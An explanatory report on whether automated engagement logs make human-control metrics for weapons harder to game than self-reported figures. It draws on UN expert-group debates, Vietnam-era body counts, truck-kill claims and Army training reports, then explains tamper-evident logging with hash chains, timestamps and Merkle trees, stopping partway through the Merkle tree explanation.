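# Whether automated logging makes measures of human control over weapons harder to game than self-reported military statistics

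## What a measure of human control is and three ways to game it

Meaningful human control is the requirement that a person with enough information, time and authority decides on the use of force. The phrase is used in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own after someone activates them. The person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news site Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The requirement also applies to the more ordinary arrangement in which software proposes a target and an operator approves or refuses it.

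Governments that promise human control over weapons will eventually have to show that they exercised it, and a number is the easiest thing to show. A human-control metric is a number meant to measure how far people controlled engagements, where an engagement is one use of a weapon against a target or a defined group of targets. Military units reporting on themselves have often submitted figures that were false, or accurate but uninformative. A weapon and its control station could instead automatically record what the operator saw, what the operator commanded and when the weapon fired, and an auditor could calculate the metric from that record. Whether this makes the metric harder to game depends on what it measures and how a unit would try to inflate it.

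### The elements of control

Accounts of meaningful human control repeatedly cite information, time, the ability to intervene and accountability. All four appear, some less clearly than others, in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The text, dated 18 December 2025, collects formulations on which the group had provisionally found consensus. It uses the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some observers distrust the change from "meaningful" to "context-appropriate". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a September 2026 side event with the phrase "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

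On information, the text would have states ensure that commanders and operators understand what a weapon can and cannot do and what effects to expect from it, and that they have interfaces they can understand. It sets no minimum time for a decision, and the nearest provisions limit how long a weapon may operate, over what area and for how many engagements. It is clearer on the ability to intervene. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should disable itself, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without them. Responsibility stays with states and individuals because nobody can transfer it to a machine. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that there can be no meaningful accountability without meaningful human control.

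Much of human control happens long before anyone fires, through testing, training and legal review. Individual engagements don't show this work, so a metric based on them covers only the control people exercise around the moment of attack. An army could score well on it without teaching its operators which mistakes the system tends to make.

The metrics below are also limited to weapons for which a person is supposed to approve each engagement. The expert group characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. When a weapon operates in that mode, the share of engagements that a person individually approved is zero by definition. Control then lies in the bounds that someone set beforehand, so an auditor would have to count missions and check whether the weapon stayed within those bounds.

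### Numbers an audit could use

The simplest candidate measure of human control is the share of engagements approved by a person. It requires honest counts of both approvals and engagements, and the count of engagements is easier to forget. It also depends on what each approval covers, since one click might authorise an attack on one vehicle or on a convoy.

Review time is the time from when the station displays a proposed target to when the operator decides. A very short review looks inadequate, though an operator who had already watched the same building for an hour may need only seconds. A long review may mean that the operator was thinking carefully or was distracted.

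The rejection rate is the share of proposed targets that the operator refuses. At first sight it is the most telling number, because a person who never says no is probably not deciding anything. But it is hard to interpret. Suppose that a fraction *b* of the proposals are bad, that the operator catches a fraction *c* of the bad ones, and that the operator wrongly refuses a fraction *f* of the good ones. The rejection rate is then

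*r* = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

This example assumes that *f* is zero for simplicity. An operator who faces 10% bad proposals and catches half of them rejects 5% of all proposals. An operator who faces 5% bad proposals and catches every one has the same rejection rate but lets no errors through. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know *b*, which requires ground truth, meaning the facts against which a reported figure could be checked. In war, those facts are often the hardest thing to get.

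The last candidate is the information displayed. An audit could list what an operator ought to see before deciding (a recent image, its age, an estimate of civilians nearby, and the system's confidence in its identification) and compute the share of engagements in which the screen showed all of it. This measure comes closest to the information element of control, but an operator may not read what the screen shows.

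Each of these numbers is a proxy for whether a person weighed the decision, and none of them measures this directly. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor, which is now called Campbell's law. Goodhart's law, which comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy in the same decade, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Review time might track careful review quite well as long as nobody's promotion depends on it. Once a commander sets a minimum of thirty seconds, operators have a reason to wait thirty seconds however carefully they review, so review time becomes a weaker sign of care. Both laws imply that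 a metric's past accuracy is poor evidence of its accuracy after an audit begins to use it, though not that measuring is useless.

### Self-reports and engagement logs

A self-report is a figure supplied by the unit whose performance it describes. When a unit reports that it reviewed 95 of its 100 engagements, headquarters receives only those totals and usually has nothing to check them against.

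In an engagement log, the weapon system and control station automatically record what was shown, commanded and fired, and when. In an invented entry, the station displays a target and a named set of images at 14:02:10, the operator presses "approve" at 14:02:51, and the weapon fires at 14:03:05. An auditor can work out from this that a person approved the engagement beforehand and that the decision took 41 seconds. The auditor can also redo the calculation in a different way, which is not possible with only a finished percentage.

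Automated logs and self-reports differ less than they seem to, because people still decide which events a log covers, hold the files, and turn thousands of entries into a percentage. If the unit calculates the percentage itself and passes on only the result, headquarters is again relying on a self-report, however good the logging system is. A log also contains only events that a machine can register, which include button presses but not scrutiny. Readers of the log therefore have to infer whether a decision was "properly reviewed" from things that usually accompany proper review.

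### From 60 to 95

This report uses one invented example throughout. A unit carries out 100 engagements. An operator properly reviewed 60, and the other 40 went ahead without any review. The true review rate is 60%, but the unit wants to show about 95%. It could review more engagements, as the metric is meant to encourage, or it could game the metric in one of three ways.

It can write false entries stating that a person approved 35 of the unreviewed engagements. This is falsification, which means entering a false record or altering an existing one to make it false. It can also leave 37 unreviewed engagements out of the count, so that 60 out of 63 appear reviewed. This is selective logging, which omits all or part of some events but records the rest accurately. Or an operator can click "approve" on 35 engagements without looking at them. This is nominal review, in which a person does give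 approval, but without the scrutiny it should involve.

| | Engagements on record | Approvals on record | Share | Untrue entries | Properly reviewed, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest record | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 | 60 of 100 |
| Falsification | 100 | 95 | 95% | 35 | 60 of 100 |
| Selective logging | 63 | 60 | 95% | 0 | 60 of 100 |
| Nominal review | 100 | 95 | 95% | 0 | 60 of 100 |

The last column never moves, and someone who sees only the percentage cannot tell which trick produced it, or whether there was one.

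The tricks leave different evidence. A false entry records an approval at a time when nobody gave one, so it may contradict other records, such as a duty roster that has the operator elsewhere. Selective logging leaves only entries that would pass inspection, so the evidence against it is outside the log. If each engagement used one munition, the stores would be short by 100 munitions, but the log would account for only 63. Nominal review creates neither kind of contradiction, because the operator was at the console and clicked at the logged time, and the number of munitions used matches the log.

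Nominal review may leave a trace in the other metrics, but not every statistic will show it. Suppose a proper review takes 60 seconds and an empty click takes two. The average over the 95 approvals falls to about 39 seconds, which ought to prompt questions. The median stays at 60 because more than half of the approvals are real, so an auditor who asks only for the median won't notice the empty clicks. An operator who knows that someone checks the average can let the screen sit for a minute before clicking.

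A unit can also combine methods. With 20 empty clicks and 16 omitted engagements, it reaches 80 approvals out of 84, again about 95%, and each irregularity is smaller than if the unit had used that method alone. Blocking one method may therefore only shift the gaming to another, so a log that makes false entries very difficult does not by itself make the percentage trustworthy.

### What states ask for

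The expert group's text of December 2025 contains no duty to record engagements. It does require "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. That clause could imply some record-keeping, since investigators need records, but it concerns suspected violations, and a human-control metric needs records of every engagement. The text would also have states mitigate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, but it provides no way to measure whether they have.

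At the group's final session under its old mandate, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the argument most relevant to records was over the word "traceable". A draft paragraph required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, urged delegates to keep these terms. Mexico, Peru and Spain also wanted the paragraph to include "traceable", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript produced by speech-recognition software. Mexico's delegate connected the term with meaningful human control and accountability.

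The British delegate understood traceability differently. She said that in technical usage it generally means being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than following a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. The United Kingdom could accept the concept if it stayed tied to explainability, but preferred to write "explainable" alone. A log could satisfy the British reading by recording the software version, the sensor data and the reasons for classifying an object as a tank, without recording who sat at the console or how long they looked.

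At the same meeting, Utrecht University, an observer speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed adding to the investigation clause that states "should retain records such as operational logs", enough to let them recount and review how the weapons functioned. The proposal was modest. It said only "should", left the records with the state that fired, and covered how the weapon functioned rather than the conduct of the person approving its use. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal" from the clause, which would at least have left room for outside investigators.

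The next day the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. The United Nations transcript of that meeting indicates that he had kept the disputed terms and added a clarification. He had also cut one clause, which appears from its numbering to be the investigation clause, down to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

The group dropped the word "traceable" from its report on the last night of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report, adopted by consensus on 4 September, does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Human Rights Watch is a campaigner, but its account fits what diplomats said afterwards. In the United Nations' *Seventh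 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria regretted the deletion of important paragraphs and the fundamental changes a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. The chair's summary at that meeting mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and effects, but does not mention tracing.

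The report does require "control and human judgment", as Türkiye quoted it on the final day in another United Nations transcript. Türkiye said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said at the later meeting that states should choose the specific forms and methods of control for themselves. If they do, each state will also choose what its own metric counts, and a figure of 95% from one army will be hard to compare with 95% from another.

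On the final day, the chair clarified the difference between a specific group of targets that the attacking personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the system picks. One approval can reasonably cover an engagement against the formation. Approving "armoured vehicles in this valley" is closer to permitting an unknown number of engagements, and an audit that counted it as one approved engagement would overstate the unit's human control.

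On 21 November 2026 the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. Some delegations had objected to "negotiate", so "develop" replaced it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A duty to keep logs could still enter the text by 2028. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a provision, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

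It is unclear whether any state publishes a human-control metric. The December 2025 text does not require states to publish one, and Anews noted that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. If a government announced a percentage but withheld the underlying records, the public would have only a self-reported figure.

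## Four features that made self-reported military statistics easy to game

Military history gives outsiders good reason to distrust the figures that units report about themselves. Much of the evidence is American, because the US armed forces collected many figures and some of their officers later wrote candidly about them. The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement would show who was winning, so US forces counted dead enemy soldiers, wrecked trucks and secure hamlets.

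Some of these figures were honest guesses that people treated as facts once they appeared on a chart in Washington. But a unit could often improve its figure without improving its performance, and four features made this easy: the unit supplied the figure itself, its officers' careers could depend on it, nobody could establish the facts, and headquarters made clear which number it wanted. A machine-made log might remove only one of these features.

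### The unit counted its own kills

The body count was the number of enemy soldiers that American and allied units reported killing. After a firefight, soldiers in a patrol or company counted the bodies they could find, often in the dark or in thick vegetation, and their leader might add an estimate for the dead whom the enemy had carried away. He radioed the number to his battalion, which added up its companies' reports and passed the total to brigade. The count then went through division to the American headquarters in Saigon and on to Washington.

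Nobody outside this chain routinely made a second count. A brigade staff that doubted a figure could usually only ask the company that had supplied it. Artillery crews seldom saw what their shells had done, and an infantry company and an artillery battery might both claim the same dead. Soldiers could not always tell from a body whether the person had been a fighter. Staffs could compare the number of reported dead with the number of captured weapons, but a dead soldier's comrades might have taken his rifle.

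Small exaggerations compound as a report moves up the chain of command. Suppose a company accurately reports 100 dead and each of the four headquarters above it raises the figure by 10%. The last one passes on 146. No officer has told a large lie, and someone who sees only the final figure cannot recover the original.

Computer processing does not turn self-reports into measurements. From 1967, American advisers in South Vietnam's districts graded hamlets every month for the Hamlet Evaluation System, and a computer tabulated the grades to show how much of the population lived in secure areas. After a revision in 1970, the advisers answered more factual questions and the computer assigned the grades. But the advisers supplying the answers still had a stake in the hamlets' progress.

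An engagement log avoids self-reporting only where the machine detects the event, as it does with a button press. If the operator types "target reviewed" into a form, the entry is still a self-report, like those in the Hamlet Evaluation System, though it is collected faster.

### Careers depended on the number

Douglas Kinnard had worked inside the reporting chain as chief of operations analysis at the Saigon headquarters in 1966 and 1967, and he returned to Vietnam as a general in 1969. In 1974, by then retired and a professor of political science, he conducted a survey for his book *The War Managers*. He sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity, according to Jones (2026). Of the 64% who completed the questionnaire, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated".

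That is about 68 generals out of 111. Even if everyone who didn't reply had disagreed, it would still be 39% of the 173. The survey does not show how large the inflation was, because it asked for opinions and "often inflated" could cover anything from rounding up to invention. The obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) quotes Kinnard telling The Washington Post that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", but the wording that Jones cites from the book is milder and safer to rely on.

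Kinnard also asked about the kill ratio, which compares enemy dead with one's own, and 55% of respondents called it a misleading way to estimate progress. The Army had to identify dead Americans, bring them home and tell their families, so a unit could hardly misstate its own losses, but it had far more freedom in reporting how many of the enemy it had killed.

In written comments, generals linked the false figures to careers. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reprints several of these comments, including one that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief [removal from command]". Another general recalled a division commander whose reports he never believed. These are individual remarks rather than survey results, but the second shows that a superior's suspicion achieves little without another count to replace the reported one.

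Career incentives have distorted routine statistics as well as the body count. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a US Army War College study, examined how officers report that their soldiers have completed mandatory training. Wong had found in 2002 that Army directives required 297 days of training from company commanders who had 256 days available, so a company could have completed at most 86% of the requirement. In 2012 the Army's inspector general looked at companies preparing to deploy in 16 locations and found that companies could not complete all the mandatory tasks at any of them. Yet the reports sent up the chain of command almost always showed 100% compliance.

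The arithmetic alone shows that many certificates were untrue, though it doesn't identify who lied. To learn how officers managed the false reporting, Wong and Gerras held discussions with scores of them, from captains to former brigade commanders and Pentagon staff. Many at first denied ever having reported anything false. Wong and Gerras write that after about twenty minutes officers would begin to hint at it, and then use phrases such as "checking the box". Because these were discussions rather than a survey, they do not show what share of officers lied or how often.

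One officer explained that the career pressure comes from being compared with other commanders. If every other company reports complete training and yours truthfully reports 85%, you are the one who failed. Similarly, if the unit that properly reviewed 60 of its 100 engagements reports 60% while its neighbours report 95%, its commander looks careless, whether or not the neighbours told the truth.

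Self-interest was only part of the explanation. Officers also said they lied to protect their soldiers' leave or because the requirement was stupid, so removing career incentives would not have ended the false reports. Electronic paperwork did not help much either. Wong and Gerras argue that people find it easier to lie when more steps separate them from the lie, so signing a false report digitally troubles an officer less than signing it by hand, and ticking a box troubles an officer less than lying to a superior in person.

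One captain's story suggests that replacing signatures with machine records would not by itself prevent false reporting. His soldiers had to take short online courses and print certificates. A nine-man squad would choose its smartest member to take the course nine times, once for each man. Each certificate proved that somebody had completed the course, but eight of the nine carried the wrong name. An engagement log can also name the wrong person if operators share a login.

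Still, the study gives some support to automation. The Army required officers to attest that they had started a feedback exercise within the previous three years. Wong and Gerras point out that a computer could easily have checked this. They wanted the Army to use sampling and audits for such minor matters instead of asking for an officer's word.

### Nobody could count the wrecks

Between 1968 and 1972 the US Air Force tried to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through southern Laos that supplied North Vietnam's forces in the South. It used an automatic detection system called Igloo White, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes. Aircraft dropped most of the system's roughly 20,000 battery-powered sensors, which mainly picked up sound or vibration. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.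 Two IBM computers there matched each signal to its sensor's known position, and analysts worked out a convoy's speed and direction.

The sensor system removed self-reporting from one part of the count, since nobody's promotion depended on whether a particular sensor went off. But it detected only moving trucks. Brigadier General William Evans explained at a 1971 Pentagon briefing that the sensors listened for trucks rather than seeing them, so aircraft bombed a zone where the trucks ought to be. Aircrews then had to judge whether they had destroyed a truck, often at night and under fire.

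The sensors could also register a real signal but misidentify its cause. Wind, thunder and frogs set them off. The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors and drove animals along the trail to cause false alarms.

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, when traffic was heaviest. It claimed 10,000 the following year and, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, 20,926 in 1970–71. Analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any given time, so the 1970–71 claim equaled about six times that fleet. The total could exceed the size of the fleet because damaged trucks could return to the road and be hit again, and North Vietnam imported replacements. But General William Momyer, who had earlier commanded the air force responsible for the campaign, observed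 that claims at times came to twice the total truck inventory.

Without a count of the wrecks, officials discounted the claims of destroyed trucks by different amounts. Senate staff wrote in April 1971 that most American officials cut the claims by about 30%, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that cut them by 75%. Out of 20,000 claimed trucks, that leaves either 14,000 or 5,000. The CIA cited agents in the enemy's ranks as evidence against the claims, but Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the 75% formula arbitrary.

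The Air Force tried to get a record from the weapon itself. The AC-130 gunship, a transport aircraft fitted with guns and night sensors, received credit for 12,741 of the 20,926 trucks, and its crews tried to videotape the picture from its low-light television or infrared sensor. These tapes were the closest thing in the campaign to an engagement log. But fires and exploding ammunition tended to blind the cameras just when an auditor would want the recording, and photo interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits. The other hits may have been real too, but even a real hit did not always destroy the truck.

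Nalty quotes two officers who disagreed about the campaign's truck-kill claims. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, was certain of them because his crews counted a kill only if the truck exploded or burned. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who had served in a tactical air control centre, thought the totals were impossible to prove.

Crews also decided whether a truck was destroyed or merely damaged. Those flying the B-57G, a bomber modified for night attack, reported hitting more than 1,900 trucks in the 1970–71 campaign and listed fewer than 100 of them as only damaged. Project CHECO (2020), the Air Force's wartime history programme, thought this made the results more impressive and gave the bombs part of the credit, but Major General Alton Slay, an Air Force deputy chief of staff for operations, later called the aircraft a "disaster". Across the whole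 campaign, Gallacher recalled about as many trucks damaged as killed. The B-57G's laser-guided bombs may explain some of the difference, but its crews may also have been quicker to call a truck destroyed.

Firing at parked trucks can show how often a hit destroys one, but not how many hits there were over Laos. *Fixed Wing Gunships in SEA* (Cole, 1971), a CHECO report, includes an appendix on a munitions test at Bien Hoa and discusses the criteria for judging the AC-130's effectiveness. Nalty writes that new criteria removed about 1,500 trucks from the 1970–71 total. That correction was about 7%, far less than the discounts outsiders applied. It is uncertain whether the test led to the new criteria.

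The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later defended the claims, at least as a starting point, because they roughly matched the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported. The figures do match if half the trucks claimed were only damaged. Claims for the first three dry seasons total about 36,000, which would mean 18,000 destroyed, and Nalty gives imports of fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970, or just under 18,000 in all. But the match depends on that assumption, and imports are an uncertain guide to losses. North Vietnam's orders rose steeply in 1971, which could have been to replace lost trucks or to prepare for the invasion it launched in March 1972. Nalty thinks preparation for the invasion is more likely, since most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the attack.

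The effect of the bombing was no easier to establish. The Air Force first reported that only 11.7% of the supplies entering Laos in 1970–71 got through without being destroyed or used along the way. Momyer later said that about a quarter had reached the troops. Thomas Thayer, who had run an office analysing the war for the Secretary of Defense, put the share at more than two thirds, though his figure apparently covered the whole interdiction effort. Momyer took the quiet spring of 1971 as conclusive proof that the bombing had worked, but a Defense Department review found that North Vietnam might have been short of supplies, or might have had plenty and been waiting for the Americans to leave.

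For a human-control metric, a machine can record an operator pressing "approve", just as it can detect a passing truck, but the operator's scrutiny is harder to detect, like the wreck in the jungle.

### Headquarters made clear which number it wanted

Career pressure gives officers a reason to look good, but they also need to know what their superiors count as success. In a story Kinnard told, which his obituary repeats, a colonel discussing the body count with a general said that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find, implying that the colonel could be replaced if his count stayed low.

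Superiors could encourage false reports without ordering them. Some commands in Vietnam did so by setting targets for the body count or ranking their units by it. There was similar pressure in the truck campaign. Nalty quotes the commander of a special operations unit, who complained that the airborne controllers who directed strikes were "telling commanders what they want to hear". In 1970 an Army War College study of professionalism found inaccurate reporting at every rank it sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general. Wong and Gerras quote a captain from that study, who said that officers had to lie, cheat and steal to "meet the statistical requirements".

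Commanders differed in how hard they pushed for high body counts. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much care, according to HistoryNet. His officers presumably had less reason to inflate it, although they filled in the same form and sent it up the same chain as everyone else. Pressure from above can therefore vary even when the reporting method doesn't, and a better method wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

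Goodhart's law can apply even to a single entry when a rule sets a threshold, because people then know which number matters and what it has to be. One captain admitted to Wong and Gerras that he had falsified a report after a roadside bomb injured a platoon leader and his replacement during a handover. A soldier's distance from the blast helped determine whether he might need evacuation for a possible brain injury. The captain changed the distance for one of the two because he believed his men would die without a leader. Similarly, an operator given a minimum review time of thirty seconds would know what number the record had to show.

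Pressure to report in detail can also make reports fewer and less accurate. In Iraq and Afghanistan, headquarters required a "storyboard", a set of slides with pictures and text, for every contact with the enemy. A senior officer said that some soldiers stopped reporting contacts because they thought the storyboards useless and wanted to avoid the work. A captain who did submit them began copying old ones when a new incident looked similar. An engagement log that ran by itself would avoid this burden, but one that made the operator type a justification after every shot would create the same incentives to skip or copy reports.

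### When self-reported figures were useful

Self-reports are sometimes reliable. Another officer told Wong and Gerras that soldiers reported quickly and accurately when they came under attack or needed a casualty evacuated, because they knew what the report was for. A unit that gives the wrong position when it asks for a helicopter harms itself. Few units have a similar reason to be truthful about how carefully they reviewed their targets, since a careless review harms people elsewhere.

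A figure can also be too high and still show a trend. If crews always claimed four trucks for every one they destroyed, a rise from 10,000 claims to 20,000 would mean real kills had doubled from 2,500 to 5,000. Defenders of the Hamlet Evaluation System similarly argued that changes across thousands of hamlets were meaningful even if many individual grades were wrong. The reasoning holds only if the exaggeration stays constant. If it grew from two claims per kill to four, the Air Force destroyed 5,000 trucks in both years.

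Some evidence suggests that exaggeration changes with circumstances. American units in recent wars rated the readiness of the local forces they worked with as red, yellow or green. A colonel told Wong and Gerras that the ratings fell to red when his unit arrived and climbed to green as it prepared to leave. The trend in these ratings would have followed the American rotation schedule more closely than the skill of the local troops.

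Cross-checks were more dependable, but they had limits. In 1971 South Vietnam's Joint General Staff told President Nguyen Van Thieu that its incursion into Laos had destroyed more than 170,000 tons of enemy ammunition. Project CHECO rejected the figure because all the supplies that had entered Laos from North Vietnam during three bombing campaigns came to 160,000 tons. The 160,000-ton figure was itself an American estimate, and the sensors missed some routes, but the claim was plainly too large. A claim of 40,000 tons would have passed this check whether or not it was true. An army's munitions stores should set a much tighter limit on its count of engagements, but they don't limit how many of those engagements it can call properly reviewed.

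An engagement log would have to change something different about each of the four features.

| Feature | Case | What an engagement log would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The unit supplies its own figure | The body count | The machine must record every engagement without waiting for the unit to report it, and someone outside the unit must be able to recalculate the total from the entries. |
| Careers depend on the figure | Certificates for training that did not happen | Officers who gain from a high figure must not control the entries, and the log must identify who really sat at the console. |
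| Nobody can establish the facts | Truck kills on the Ho Chi Minh Trail | The log must hold evidence of scrutiny as well as of approval, or auditors must have another way to test for it. |
| Headquarters makes clear which number it wants | The general's reply about brigade commanders; the altered blast distance | Auditors must be able to calculate measures that no commander has set as a target, and omitting an engagement must leave a visible gap. |

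## How an engagement log resists falsification

Suppose the unit with 100 engagements and 60 proper reviews has logged everything honestly for a month, and its commander then learns that headquarters expects 95%. If the log is an ordinary computer file, someone with an administrator's password can add 35 approvals in a few minutes, and the file will look as if they had always been there. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the problem that digital documents are easy to change and that a change need not leave any mark on the disk that holds them.

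A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect that a record has been altered, though it does not necessarily prevent the alteration. The methods are decades old and run on ordinary computers. They make it almost impossible for a commander to improve last month's record undetected, but they give much less protection against someone who arranges for the record to be false from the start.

### Hashes and hash chains

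A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a record. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the record is a line of text or an hour of video. Changing even one bit of the record changes the code. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same code, or to reconstruct the video from its code.

An army can therefore commit itself to a record now and reveal it later. Haber and Stornetta first considered a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that would keep a copy of every document. They saw that such a service could read the documents, would need a lot of storage and might lose or damage its copies. No army would send its targeting video to such a service, but it could send the video's 32-byte hash. When the army eventually produces the video, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one sent earlier.

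If a record is short and predictable, such as the word "approved" and an operator's number, an outsider could discover its contents by hashing every likely version and seeing which one matches the record's hash. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this.

Separate hashes show that individual entries have not changed, but they do not show that the entries are still in their original order. A hash chain does. The computer calculates each new code from the new entry and the previous code together:

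*C*ₙ = *H*(*C*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *X*ₙ),

where *X*ₙ is the *n*th entry, *H* is the hash function and the two bars mean that the computer joins the pieces before hashing them. Every code depends on all the entries before it. If someone changes entry 40 of 100, codes 40 to 100 all change. The paper equivalent, which Haber and Stornetta describe, is a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages.

Someone who holds the whole log can still alter it, because a computer can recalculate those 61 codes in far less than a second. The protection comes from codes that have already left the unit. If an inspector received code 100 at the end of the month, the last code in the altered log will not match it. If the last code the inspector received was code 30, the unit can rewrite every later entry undetected. How often the unit sends out codes is therefore likely to matter more than which hash function it uses.

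Publishing a code prevents anyone from changing it later. The company Surety has run a hash chain based on Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with the then-current code, printed in The New York Times. Anyone altering a record behind that code would also have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper.

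### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature shows whose key was used to sign a piece of data. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to produce a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. If a control station signs each code it sends, the army cannot later claim that the inspectors received a different one. But the signature identifies only the key, not the person using it. It also doesn't prove when a record was signed, because the keyholder can sign it today and date it last March.

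Haber and Stornetta proposed a time-stamping service to establish when a document existed. A client sends in the document's hash, and the service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate. The service does not have to keep any documents. Its operator could still conspire with a client to backdate one, which would be a serious worry if a defence ministry ran the service for its own army.

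Haber and Stornetta proposed linking the certificates. Each one contains its number, the time, the client's identity, the client's hash and information from the previous certificate. The client also learns who made the next request. A challenger who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, check that it contains the earlier hash, and continue along the chain until satisfied. The service can't backdate a new document because other clients already hold the certificates from that period. It can't postdate one either, because the certificate would have to contain information from requests that nobody has made yet. The only remaining way to cheat is to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most persistent challenger.

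They also designed a version without a central service. The document's hash seeds a random-number generator, which picks *k* witnesses from all the participants, and each witness signs the hash and the time. A forger needs a document whose hash picks only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of the participants would help him, he can expect to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ documents. If half would help, that is about a million attempts with 20 witnesses, which a computer can manage easily, and about a billion billion with 60. Treaty members could witness one another's engagement hashes, although allies who always signed for each other would weaken the protection.

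Even a perfect timestamp shows only when someone stamped the record. Haber and Stornetta warned that if time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only that nobody backdated the document. If a unit sends its log for stamping at midnight, it can alter the log until then. They proposed making the stamping part of the event. For example, a telephone switch could require linking information from the previous call before processing the next one. Similarly, a control station could hash its record at the moment the operator gives the command.

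Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explained how to establish the earliest and latest times a document could have been created. It must have been created after a certain moment if it includes something nobody could have predicted before then, and before an event that other people observed if it was used to cause that event. An inspector could send each control station a fresh random number every morning to include in that day's entries, and collect the resulting codes in the evening. The unit could then have produced those entries only on that day.

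Prompt sealing is especially useful when nobody yet knows which records will cause trouble. Haber and Stornetta call such documents "tamper-unpredictable". A company that stamps every document when it is created can't doctor the few that later prove incriminating. A military example is a strike that looks routine when it is logged but is found a week later to have hit a wedding. A review rate is different because a commander knows before the month begins that a high percentage will please headquarters, so he can have his people produce flattering entries from the first day.

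### When someone takes over the machine

A control station near the front may fall into the hands of someone who wants to rewrite its log. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 paper by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a log designed for this situation. The exposed machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to calculate an authentication code for the first entry, hashes the key to get the next key, and erases the old one. It repeats these steps for each later entry.

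An attacker who seizes the machine after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501, but he can't work out any earlier key because nobody can run the hash function backwards. If he alters entry 212, he can't give it a valid authentication code. The trusted computer still has the starting key, so it can calculate all the later keys and check the whole log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that their scheme can't protect entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because he can make it write whatever he wants. Cryptography also can't stop him from deleting the log. It can only ensure that the trusted computer can detect the deletion, provided that the machine eventually makes contact. A machine with a constant, reliable connection wouldn't need the scheme, because it could send each entry away as it was written.

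They also suggested that exposed machines record one another's current codes. If an attacker rewrote one log, the old codes would remain in other logs that he did not control. If a hundred control stations linked their logs this way, a dishonest crew at one station would have little chance of hiding a change. The links would help less if the general who commanded all the stations wanted the change.

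The design assumes that no one falsifies entries before an outsider captures the machine. But the people who want a false engagement record may be running the machine from the first entry.

### Finding one entry in a million

To check a single entry in a very long log that uses a hash chain, an inspector has to work through the codes from that entry to the latest one the inspector holds. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter.

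For a log with four entries, the computer hashes each entry to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄. It hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ together to get *h*₃₄. It then hashes *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together to get a single code, the root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates how a change to any entry alters every hash above it, including the root.

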